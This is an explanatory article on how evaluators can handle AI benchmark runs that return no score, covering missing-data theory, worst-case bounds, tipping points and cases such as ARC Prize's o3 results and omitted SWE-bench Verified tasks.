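# Rerunning or narrowing the claim after an incomplete AI evaluation

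## What an incomplete evaluation leaves to decide

In an AI evaluation, an AI system attempts a set of tasks and an evaluator scores the results. Companies and public bodies run evaluations to compare models, or to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and they usually report the share of tasks the system solved. Often some of the planned runs produce nothing to score because a connection dropped, a time limit ran out or the model declined the task, which makes the evaluation a partial failure. The evaluator can then repeat runs, or keep the runs that worked and claim less, and these two choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

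Official guidance leaves much of this choice to the evaluator. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union to study how to test AI. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to document each problem, assess whether it warrants rerunning the affected part, and record what they did about it. The document's scope excludes how to interpret results, and therefore what an evaluator may claim while some results are missing.

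### From tasks to a percentage

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at a task is a run, which Anthropic calls a "trial". A scorer judges the run. The scorer may be code that checks whether a program works, a second language model that reads the answer, or a person. Many current evaluations test agents, which are models combined with software, called a harness, that lets them use tools and act over many steps.

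For pass-or-fail tasks, an evaluation's score is the number of tasks solved divided by the number of tasks that count. A partial failure first causes trouble in the denominator. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four tasks. The model gets one right and one wrong. On the third, the scoring code breaks, and on the fourth, a grader model returns a verdict that the software cannot read. Inspect reports 50%, one out of two, because the last two tasks drop out of the denominator. If the third run had instead broken off while the model was still working, an optional setting could have scored the unfinished work as wrong, making the score one out of three.

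We will use a larger example from here on. An evaluator gives an agent 200 tasks, one run each, and plans to claim that the agent solves more than half of them. Only 160 runs return a usable score, and 96 of those are successes. The other 40 return nothing. The 200 tasks are the target set, which is everything the evaluator planned to cover and wants to make a claim about. The 160 tasks with usable scores are the completed subset, on which the agent's success rate is 96/160, or 60%.

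### How runs fail

Evaluators usually reach a model over the internet, through a company that hosts it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, sent the same questions to the same open models through different hosts. It reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that some hosts rejected requests for arriving too fast, some returned empty or truncated answers, and a few calls ran past a ten-minute timeout. Epoch AI considers such provider errors the biggest source of errors in evaluation, and they affect the newest models most.

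Many other runs end because they reach a limit set by the evaluator, which may be on time, steps, or tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of all failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, had ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with one harness to 68% with another. In *EngiWorld* (2026), which tests agents on professional engineering software, a cap on steps ended 1,501 of the 3,366 failed runs analysed. *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the guidelines for the public test collection Inspect Evals, recommends having a capable model attempt a task first to confirm that the limit leaves enough room.

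In a refusal, the model responds but declines to do the task, often because of safeguards its developer built in. Refusals become more noticeable as other faults are fixed. After the maintainers of Terminal-Bench gave every task eight hours in version 4.0, frontier models rarely or never timed out, and the remaining errors were largely refusals and answers over the token limit. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, when a model refuses, Inspect scores whatever the agent produced unless the evaluator turns on a setting that counts refusals as errors.

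Agents also need an environment to work in, typically a virtual machine or an isolated container, and these can crash or fail to start. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, it ran only 477 of the 500 tasks. Epoch AI attributes the gap to infrastructure problems.

Sometimes a run finishes but the software cannot parse a model's output. Inspect's standard scorers mark an answer wrong if the tested model ignored the required format. If the grader model's verdict is unreadable, Inspect records no score, because the fault lies in the grading.

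An invalid task is harder to notice because it returns a score like any other. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one, the test required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. An evaluator who discovers such a defect later has one more result without a usable score. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the cause is more likely a broken task than an incapable model.

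Finally, the evaluator may lose access because a provider withdraws the model or an agreed testing period ends. Less severe access problems are fairly common. For example, Epoch AI dropped several hosts from one comparison because their token limits were too low for the model to finish its answers.

Whether any of these events counts as missing data depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A timeout is a failure if the question is what the agent can do within the time limit, but it leaves the result unknown if the question is what the agent can do at all. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limit to as much as 32 times the original, most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared, because many of the timed-out runs had only needed more time. The sensible minimum is to record which event ended each run. *BIM-Edit* (2026), which tests models on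 editing digital plans of buildings, does this with a classifier that labels the first attempt at every task as executed, budget exhausted, crash, API error, timeout or other.

### The unknown term

A piece of arithmetic connects the completed subset to the target set:

> full score = (share completed × score on the completed part) + (share missing × unknown score on the missing part)

In the example, the score is 60% on 80% of the tasks and unknown on the other 20%. If *u* is the unknown score, the full score is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × *u* = 0.48 + 0.20*u*.

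This is an identity, so it requires no assumption about why the runs failed. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply it to election polls, where the missing part is the people who do not answer. They trace its use for this purpose to a 1989 paper by Manski. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) gives the same equation for the average of any quantity and warns that, in general, the observed data alone give no strongly robust estimate of the average in the missing part. Any value an evaluator substitutes for *u* has to come from new runs or from an assumption, but the full score is already bounded because *u* must lie between 0 and 1.

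### Four responses, four questions

An evaluator facing the 40 missing runs has four courses open, and each deals with *u* in its own way.

| Response | What happens to *u* | Result in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | New runs measure it | Open until the runs return | How many of the 200 tasks does the agent solve when its runs can finish? |
| Narrow the claim | It drops out, along with the 40 tasks | 96/160 = 60% | How many does it solve among the tasks that returned a score? |
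| Count missing runs as failures | The evaluator sets it to 0 | 96/200 = 48% | How many of the 200 did the agent and its whole setup deliver, as run? |
| Make no claim | It stays unknown | None | Do these data support a verdict at all? |

The intended claim, that the agent solves more than half of the tasks, is true on the second row and false on the third. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who takes the 60% as the result for all 200 tasks is assuming that *u* is also 60%. That assumption would be reasonable if the 40 tasks had dropped out purely by chance, but not under informative missingness, where the absence of a result is related to the score it would have had, as when the hardest tasks take longest and time out.

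All four responses occur in practice. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how reliably models can operate particle physics software, discards provider errors, timeouts and missing responses, then repeats those calls. It includes a model in the published comparison only once the model has valid records for all 28 main tasks and three additional ones. Reruns do not always help. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), five Terminal-Bench tasks that had timed out did so again with a one-hour limit, and the paper kept them in the denominator. If the only fault was in the scorer, the evaluator can score the stored output again without a rerun.

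OpenAI's figure for 477 of 500 problems is a narrowed claim. *JMed48k* (2026), drawn from Japanese medical licensing exams, instead counts refusals, unreadable answers, errors and missing items as wrong. It does this so that every model has the same denominator and none gains by abstaining on difficult questions. The second reason is a good one for refusals but weaker for dropped connections, where the model gets a zero for a failure it did not cause.

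The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation has used two of these responses for the same model. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 at medium reasoning effort returned answers to 93 of 100 puzzles. The foundation scored the other seven as wrong and published 53%. At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100, with 82% accuracy on those, and the foundation made no claim and left the result off its leaderboard. Counting the 63 missing puzzles as failures would have given roughly 30%, some 50 points lower than the accuracy on the returned puzzles.

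Other evaluators handle different types of failure differently. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes infrastructure failures but counts an agent's timeout as a failed task. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic, retries temporary faults, scores consistent refusals as failures and reports them separately. Epoch AI's rule depends on what it is measuring. When it compared hosting companies, it retried each question up to three times and scored any remaining error as a failure, because it wanted to measure the hosts' unreliability. For its public benchmark results, which measure models, it keeps retrying until no errors remain, except in pathological cases.

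Drug trials have a more developed version of this distinction. A patient may stop taking the treatment halfway through a trial. In ICH (2020), the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators, holds that different ways of handling such an event reflect different clinical questions, so a trial's planners should choose the one that fits their question. Its training material separates these events from values that are missing because a patient left the study. Missing values are a limitation of the data, which the analysis has to address without changing the question. A timeout under a limit that is part of the test resembles a patient stopping treatment, while a server crash resembles a patient leaving the study.

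### What the confidence interval covers

The evaluator in the example will probably report the 60% score with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 68%. The usual formula for the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 160, or about 0.039, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

The 95% describes the method used to compute the interval. If someone repeatedly drew 160 tasks from a large stock of similar tasks, ran the agent on each batch and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the agent's true success rate on the stock. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, although many people read it that way. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that a high proportion of respondents overstate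 how certain it is that the interval contains the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to misreadings of this kind.

The appropriate width of the interval also depends on which tasks it refers to. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the simple formula gives valid intervals for the wider population but needlessly wide ones for the fixed list. A fixed list removes the variation from sampling questions and leaves only the agent's own variation from run to run, which can still be considerable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score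 from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked.

Under either reading, the interval does not cover the 40 missing tasks. It is calculated only from the 60% score and the 160 completed tasks, so it would be the same if 40,000 tasks had gone missing. At best it describes tasks of the kind that return a score. More data of the same sort would not fix this, because with 1,600 of 2,000 tasks completed and the same score, the interval would shrink to about 58% to 62%, but a fifth of the target set would still be unknown. Dominitz and Manski make this point about a presidential poll of July 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and heard from 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%, but their published margin of error of 2.8 points reflected only chance variation in who was sampled.

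The same restriction applies to significance tests. If the agent actually solved exactly half of such tasks, the chance of its solving 96 or more out of 160 would be about 0.7%. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable to the claim as the one observed if there were no effect. An evaluator who announces "more than half" whenever the p-value is below 5% will do so wrongly in at most 5% of evaluations of an agent that is no better than half. This is the false positive rate. The guarantee holds for a procedure settled in advance, and it can fail if there is a forking path, an analysis choice that would have gone differently had the data come out differently. Even with the procedure settled, the 0.7% applies only to the tasks that returned, and it would be the same if the agent could solve none of the missing 40.

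## Finding out why results are missing

Whether the agent would have done as well on the 40 missing tasks as on the 160 completed ones depends on what stopped the missing runs. An evaluator can learn a lot about this from existing records, but rarely enough to settle the question. A classification from statistics explains why.

### Three kinds of missing data

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. Statisticians still sort missing data into three kinds that go back to that paper.

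Data are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if every result had the same chance of disappearing. The textbook page *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that runs out of batteries. The same would happen in an AI evaluation if a server went down for ten minutes while the tasks were running in shuffled order. The completed tasks would then be a random sample of the target set, so their 60% would be a fair estimate for all 200 tasks, though less precise than the result of a full run.

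Data are *missing at random* if the chance of losing a result depends only on things the evaluator recorded. A scale may fail more often on a soft surface, but this does no harm if someone noted the surface each time. Results would also be missing at random if the evaluator sent 100 short tasks to one hosting company and 100 long tasks to another, and the second company dropped 40 connections regardless of how the agent was doing.

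| Tasks | Planned | Returned | Solved | Success rate on returned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| Long | 100 | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 160 | 96 | 60% |

The 60% is now too high because the completed subset has too few long tasks, and the agent does worse on those. The evaluator can correct for this because the long tasks that returned are a fair sample of all the long tasks. The agent would probably have solved about 40% of the missing ones too, which makes the full score (72% + 40%) / 2, or 56%. Carpenter and Smuk (2021), in *Missing data*, give the general rule that among cases that match on the recorded variables, the missing values have the same distribution as the observed ones, so an analyst can use the observed ones to fill the gaps.

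Data are *missing not at random* if the chance of losing a result depends on the missing value itself, even among cases that match on everything recorded. Suppose the 40 long tasks timed out because the agent was stuck and kept trying. Then 40% is too high an estimate for them, and the table doesn't show by how much. The evaluator can only look for more information about the cause or test how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the missing scores.

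Timeouts often remove questions that the model is less likely to get right. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles from a question-and-answer website, with a ten-minute limit per call. They later reran some of the puzzles for which a model had returned nothing, and recovered 26 results for Grok 4.7 and 12 for Kimi K3. Including these results lowered Grok's accuracy from 55.0% to 50.6% and Kimi's from 65.0% to 62.9%. These figures imply that Grok solved only 4 of its 26 recovered puzzles and Kimi 3 of its 12, less than half the rate at which either model solved the puzzles it had answered the first time. After the reruns, 20 results for Grok and 26 for Kimi were still missing.

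The phrase "missing at random" is confusing because it sounds like pure chance. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that even statisticians have used it inconsistently. Missingness is informative in both the second and third kinds, but the evaluator's records can account for it only in the second.

An evaluator cannot answer that question from the records alone, because testing whether missingness depends on the missing scores would require those scores. Carpenter and Smuk conclude that data can never definitively distinguish the second kind from the third. An evaluator can find evidence against the first kind, but to choose between the other two has to argue from what is known about the cause.

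### The ARC Prize test of o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025 ARC Prize ran OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 740 tasks from two versions of its puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI. Results at low and medium effort were nearly complete, and the largest gap it noted was seven missing answers from o3 at medium effort. At high effort, most runs timed out or got no response. About six weeks later, ARC Prize published complete scores for the same settings in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, so readers can see how far off the partial results were.

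| Model at high effort | Benchmark | Answers returned, April | Accuracy on those | Score published in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 37 of 100 | 82% | 60.8% |
| o4-mini | ARC-AGI-1 | 29 of 100 | 89% | 58.7% |
| o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 15 of 120 | 6% | 6.5% |
| o4-mini | ARC-AGI-2 | 11 of 120 | 18% | 6.1% |

ARC Prize had to decide what to publish before it had the June scores, but it found two warning signs in the April data. Answers that came back sooner were more often correct, and at lower effort settings the models tended to fail the tasks that never got an answer at high effort. It concluded that the high-effort figures would probably overstate what the models could do, so it left them off the leaderboard and reported them only in the text, as an upper bound at best.

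On ARC-AGI-1 this was the right decision. The 82% for o3 was 21 points above the June score. Counting the 63 missing puzzles as failures would have been worse, giving a score of about 30%, which was about 31 points too low. The partial results also wrongly ranked o4-mini above o3. On ARC-AGI-2 there were too few answers to conclude much, since a score of 18% meant two correct puzzles out of 11. The June scores may be slightly low, because any task without an output counts as incorrect, according to the notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

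ARC Prize's own software was part of the cause. It called models only "synchronously", which means the connection stays open until the whole answer is ready, and these connections kept timing out at higher reasoning levels. Harder puzzles took longer, so their results were the ones that went missing. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that missing results are harmless just because the model did not cause the failure.

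### Checking a partial failure

An evaluator can make ARC Prize's two comparisons, and several others, after almost any partial failure. The most direct comparison is to check how other systems did on the missing tasks. Suppose another model has results for all 200 tasks in the running example and solved 65% of the 160 completed tasks but only 40% of the 40 missing ones. Then the missing tasks are probably harder, and the agent's 60% is probably too high.

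This works because models tend to fail on the same tasks. On the puzzles that every model returned, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 failed 73% of those that GPT-6.1 failed, compared with 28% of puzzles overall. The overlap is far from complete, so another model's results are only a rough guide to what this agent would have scored. The check also needs a fair number of missing tasks. With 160 completed and 40 missing, a gap of less than about 17 points could easily be chance, so finding no clear difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. A model that ran without the same limit is best, since one that timed out on the same tasks adds little information.

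When runs stopped at a limit, it helps to compare the lengths of the completed and missing tasks. Length has to be measured by something known for every task, such as the number of tokens another system needed, because a run that was cut off gives only a minimum. Longer tasks are usually harder. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), models attempted 160 accounting tasks under fixed budgets. Wherever a model's spending and score were significantly related, it scored lower on the tasks where it spent more. If the missing tasks are mostly long, the score on the completed tasks is probably too high.

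Breaking down missing results by category can reveal a gap that the total doesn't show. *SlopBench* (2026), which measures repetitive writing, was missing only 1.15% of its outputs. But 77 of the 232 missing outputs came from one model's workplace chats. They made up more than a quarter of the expected outputs there, including every output for six of the 27 scenarios. *SlopBench* recalculated the ranking using only scenarios that all eighteen models had completed. The top and bottom stayed the same, and seven models in the middle moved, though none by more than the uncertainty already published for its rank. This is reassuring about the ranking, but it doesn't show how the model would have written in the six missing scenarios.

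A logistic regression can combine these comparisons. Carpenter and Smuk begin by marking each record 1 if it is complete and 0 if it is not, then use the regression to estimate the probability that a record is complete from the other variables. For an evaluation, those variables would be length, category, host and other systems' success. One of their examples is a study of people born in Britain in a single week of 1958. Whether someone had qualifications at 23 predicted whether their record was complete, but much of that link disappeared once the analysis accounted for whether they had been in care as a child. An evaluator might likewise find that category no longer matters once length is in the model. If any variable predicts which results are missing, they are probably not missing completely at random. Even if none does, the cause may be something nobody recorded.

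For timeouts, the order in which results came back is often the most revealing record. In the running example, the evaluator could sort the 160 completed runs by duration and divide them into four groups of 40. If the agent solved 30 tasks in the fastest group, then 26, 22 and 18, its success rate fell from 75% to 45% as runs got longer. The unfinished runs would probably have had a success rate below 45%, but it would be rash to estimate a specific figure by extending the trend. If o3 solved the same puzzles in its April and June runs, the June score implies that it could solve nearly half of the 63 missing ones. The order of return also means little if it reflects a queue at the host, or if the evaluator started the easy tasks first, so it is better to use each run's duration than the time at which it finished.

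Sorting the errors by cause is quick if the evaluator recorded how each run ended. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, had no usable score for 38 of its 7,952 results. Twenty-eight came from one question about rheumatic fever, for which the benchmark had supplied an outdated rule. Six were replies that the scorer could not parse, three were timeouts at the provider, and one was a call that the provider rejected because it had received too many. The outdated rule is unrelated to the models' ability, so those 28 missing scores are much less worrying than 28 timeouts would be. *AusClinBench* also left out two models, one because the provider rejected every call and the other because 67 of its 284 replies were empty.

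However, an error label describes the event that ended a run, and the same event can have different causes. "Timeout" covers both an agent that kept repeating the same steps and one that was a minute from finishing. To tell them apart, someone has to read the logs, which Anthropic calls transcripts. These are the complete record of a run, including the model's outputs and tool use. Benchek and colleagues had accounting experts check low-scoring runs to confirm that the model had really made a mistake, and they corrected any problems the experts found. Reading logs in the same way can show whether an unfinished run was making progress.

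With 40 missing runs, the evaluator should probably read all of them. If an agent got stuck in a loop in nine of the 40, a random sample of ten would miss all nine about one time in twenty. With thousands of missing runs, the evaluator will have to sample, and should include some runs with each type of error. The evaluator should also start soon, since a crash can destroy the log as well as the score. UK AISI's Inspect software, for instance, keeps the records needed to recover a crashed evaluation for only three days. Even with a complete log, the evaluator has to judge whether the agent would have succeeded, because the log only shows what it did before it stopped.

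### When the failure is a result

Some runs without an answer are results rather than missing data. Benchek and colleagues score a run as zero if the model caused the failure, such as by giving an empty or malformed answer or using up the budget without submitting anything. They exclude runs that failed because of a provider error or a system fault. This is a sensible general rule, but it can be hard to apply.

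Missing results are easiest to interpret when the model ran out of budget, provided that the claim mentions the budget. In *APEX-Accounting*, the software showed the model its remaining budget at each step and gave it one more turn to answer when its tokens ran out, so a model that still submitted nothing had failed at part of the job. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 11.8% with $1 per task to 55.2% with $50. The lower score is a valid measure of what the model can do with $1 per task, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of whether the model can do accounting.

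The computer that the agent works on is a harder case, because memory and processing power are partly equipment and partly a condition of the test. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of computing resources. The most generous setup scored 6 percentage points higher than the tightest. Up to about three times the resources specified for a task, the extra capacity mainly prevented spurious crashes. Beyond that, it helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before. An evaluator could therefore treat crashes that go away with moderately more resources as equipment failures, but adding much more than that makes the test easier.

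When the cause is unclear, it helps to change one part of the setup and see whether the failure goes away. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* did this with five Terminal-Bench tasks that timed out at every level of reasoning effort. They also timed out for a second agent, and this pattern suggests a fault in the tests. But when the researchers ran one of the five with a dummy agent that changed nothing, the test finished within the original limit and failed normally, so it could run to the end, at least when there was no work to check. Keeping all five in the results therefore seems reasonable, though one task is weak evidence about the other four. The comparison between the agents was unaffected either way, because both timed out on the same tasks.

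Unreadable answers and refusals are usually results too. *AusClinBench* describes its six unparseable replies as real model behaviour and did not rerun them, but it left them out of the denominator. The rule in *APEX-Accounting* would have counted them as zeros. Two came from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had given an answer and then a corrected one. There were so few such replies in the main test that counting them as wrong would have lowered that model's score only from 74.3% to 73.7%, and Claude Fable 5's from 82.2% to 81.0%.

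Refusals can also be correct behaviour. *JMed48k* removed the images from medical exam questions, and some GPT-5 models replied, in the required format, that the figure was missing. Scoring these replies as wrong, like any other refusal, is fair when measuring accuracy, but they would count in a model's favour in a test of whether it reports that it lacks the information to answer.

After separating the two groups, the evaluator counts the model's failures in the score and leaves the equipment failures as missing data. The checks above then apply to the equipment failures, which may still be concentrated in the hardest tasks, as they were for ARC Prize. If the gap is too large or too uneven to report a score, the evaluator can say so. ARC Prize's current testing policy allows it to omit a reasoning level that it could not complete reliably, but requires it to state and explain the omission.

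### When people withhold the tasks

All of these checks require a list of the tasks that should have been included. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into a problem that left it without one. In early 2025 it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. It began a second experiment that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

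By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back certain tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. AI helps most on such tasks, so the experiment was losing the strongest evidence of a speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

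In the raw results, developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes the real speedup is probably larger, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how large. Comparing completed tasks with missing ones would not have helped, because a task that nobody submits has no log, length or category. METR learned about these unsubmitted tasks by asking the developers. It could see a different loss in its data, where some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had been assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

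Repeating the experiment in the same form would have lost the same kind of tasks, so METR is working on changes to the design. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to get more developers to comply. Giving developers a fixed set of tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit. METR could also assign each developer to work with or without AI for the whole study. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but those who dislike working without AI would have even more reason to stay away, and a real effect would be harder to detect.

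## How far the missing results could change the conclusion

An evaluator who cannot tell why results are missing can still calculate how much they could change the score. In the running example, the agent solved 96 of the 160 tasks that returned a score. If it had failed all 40 missing tasks, its score on the full 200 would be 96/200, or 48%. If it had solved them all, its score would be 136/200, or 68%. The full score must lie between these worst-case bounds, whatever stopped the runs. The bounds are 20 percentage points apart because 20% of the tasks are missing.

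The economist Charles Manski developed this approach. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), he points out that researchers who disagree about why data are missing can still agree on the bounds. The method also works for tasks marked on a scale, where the evaluator fills the gaps first with the lowest possible mark and then with the highest. The time an agent takes has no maximum, so its average has no upper bound, but its median does. If a fifth of the times are missing, the median for all tasks must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the recorded times.

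The bounds become less useful as more results go missing. When o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, with 82% accuracy, the bounds ran from about 30% to 93%. The later score of 60.8% fell inside that range, but so would most other scores. To calculate the bounds, the evaluator also has to know how many results are missing, and METR did not know how many tasks its developers had held back.

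### Bounds and the confidence interval

The 95% confidence interval in the example runs from 52% to 68%. Its upper end matches the upper bound only by coincidence. The lower ends differ, which matters because an evaluator who looked only at the interval would think the claim of "more than half" was safe. Running more tasks with the same share missing would narrow the interval but not the bounds.

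The bounds are enough for a claim about these 200 tasks, but a claim about similar tasks in general must also allow for sampling error in each bound. A score of 48% on 200 tasks has a confidence interval of about 41% to 55%, and a score of 68% has one of about 62% to 74%. A range that allows for both sampling error and missing results therefore runs from about 41% to 74%, more than twice the width of the interval the evaluator planned to report.

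Dominitz and Manski propose a single figure for pollsters who want one. They report the midpoint of the bounds with a "total margin of error", which combines the largest possible sampling error with the largest possible error from missing answers:

> total margin of error = ½ × √(*r*² / *N* + *m*²)

Here *r* is the share completed, *N* is the number completed and *m* is the share missing. In the example, the midpoint is 58% and the total margin is about 10.5 points. Nearly all of that margin comes from the missing tasks, since sampling alone would give about 3 points. The margin is a typical error in the worst case, comparable to a standard error rather than a 95% interval.

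The same formula shows how little the July 2024 poll could establish without assumptions. The conventional estimate of Donald Trump's support, leaving out undecided voters, was 54.4% plus or minus 2.5 points. Dominitz and Manski get 50.1% plus or minus 49.3 points when they allow for the nearly 99% of voters who had not answered.

### The tipping point

The bounds show that the claim of "more than half" could be false. To judge how likely that is, the evaluator can work out how badly the agent would have to do on the missing tasks. The full score is 0.48 + 0.20*u*, where *u* is the success rate on the missing tasks, so it exceeds 50% only if *u* exceeds 10%. The claim therefore holds only if the agent would solve at least 5 of the 40 missing tasks. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* describes this as inverting a bound, in which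 the analyst sets the result at the point where the conclusion changes and solves for the unknown.

Judging whether *u* exceeds 10% is much easier than estimating *u*. In the earlier illustrations, the agent solved 45% of the slowest completed tasks, and another model solved 40% of the missing ones. On that evidence, the agent seems likely to solve at least five of the 40 missing tasks. However, Grok 4.7 solved only about 15% of the puzzles that Sharma and colleagues recovered. At that rate, the agent's full score would be 51%, barely enough to support the claim.

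The tipping point is different for a stronger claim, such as showing at the 5% level that the agent solves more than half of similar tasks in general. That takes 113 successes out of 200, so the agent would need to solve 17 of the 40 missing tasks, or about 43%. Matching the other model's 40% would not be enough.

Clinical researchers use tipping points in the same way. *Reduced All-Cause Mortality in the ETHOS Trial of Budesonide/Glycopyrrolate/Formoterol* compares death rates among patients taking different drug combinations for chronic lung disease. After retrieving as many records as they could, the researchers still did not know whether 10 patients on the three-drug combination and 5 on a two-drug combination were alive after a year. If all 5 had survived and 8 of the 10 had died the day after contact ended, the three-drug combination would still have had a significantly lower death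 rate. Before the extra records were retrieved, a six- to sevenfold rise in the death rate after patients withdrew from the three-drug group would have made the result non-significant, but with those records included, it would have taken more than a 227-fold rise.

A small share of missing results can change a conclusion. *Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials* (Fong, Ford and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 117 heart trials with statistically significant results. The typical trial lost track of only 2% of its patients. But 16% of the trials lost significance if missing patients in the treatment group were assumed to have three times the event rate of those who stayed, while missing patients in the control group had the same rate as those who stayed. Under milder assumptions, as few as 2% of the trials lost significance. Only 6 of the 91 trials that had lost patients discussed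 what this meant for their results.

### Narrowing the range with assumptions

An evaluator who knows something about the missing tasks can use it to narrow the bounds. Suppose the agent would have solved between 20% and 60% of them. The upper figure is its rate on the completed tasks, which is reasonable if the missing tasks are no easier, and the lower figure is a judgement. The full score then lies between 52% and 60%, and the claim holds across that range. When Dominitz and Manski tried assuming that between 30% and 70% of the poll's non-respondents supported Trump, the total margin fell from 49.3 to 19.7 points.

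Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." The observed results cannot refute an assumption about the missing ones, so the evaluator has to defend it on other grounds. For example, the 56% estimate from the table of short and long tasks relied on the missing long tasks being like the completed ones. Without that assumption, the range is 48% to 68% again, even though the evaluator knows the length of every task. Dominitz and Manski make the same point about pollsters who weight responses by age or sex.

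### Omitted tasks on SWE-bench Verified

Several developers have published SWE-bench Verified scores that leave out some of its 500 tasks, which lets readers compute bounds for real models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives a score of 54.6%, which omits 23 problems whose solutions could not run on the company's infrastructure. It lists these problems by name and gives a score of 52.1% if they all count as failures. OpenAI did not give the upper bound, which is 56.7% if they all count as successes.

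The omitted tasks were not a random sample. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) gives the number of tasks from each software project in the benchmark. Comparing those counts with OpenAI's list shows that OpenAI omitted 7 of the 34 tasks from matplotlib, a plotting library, but only 2 of the 231 from Django, a web framework. The omitted tasks were not necessarily harder, but this difference is a reason not to assume that the model would also have scored 54.6% on them.

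Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 tasks, typically because their tests need network access or their software versions conflict. Epoch AI argues that this hardly matters. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solves all of the other 484 tasks and none of the 16. Epoch AI also notes that GPT-5 mini scored 59.9% on the benchmark developers' own leaderboard, which covers all 500 tasks, and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. Between them, earlier leaderboard runs had solved 11 of the 16.

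The GPT-5 mini comparison is the best of these arguments because it uses actual results instead of an assumption. It implies that the model solved about 10 of the 16 tasks, close to its usual rate. However, it covers only one model, and a stronger or weaker one might do relatively better or worse on those tasks. Eleven of the 16 tasks had at least one success, which shows that most are solvable but is weaker evidence about their difficulty. If nearly all the other 484 tasks also had at least one success, that would suggest the excluded tasks were harder than average.

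Epoch AI also notes that developers calculate scores over different numbers of tasks. GPT-5's score covers 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covers 489, while scores for later Anthropic models cover all 500. The table shows how far the omitted tasks could change the scores.

| Model | Score | Tasks counted | If all omitted tasks failed | If all omitted tasks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 477 | 52.1% | 56.7% |
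| GPT-5 mini, with Epoch AI's exclusions | 59.8% | 484 | 57.9% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 477 | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 500 | 74.5% | 74.5% |

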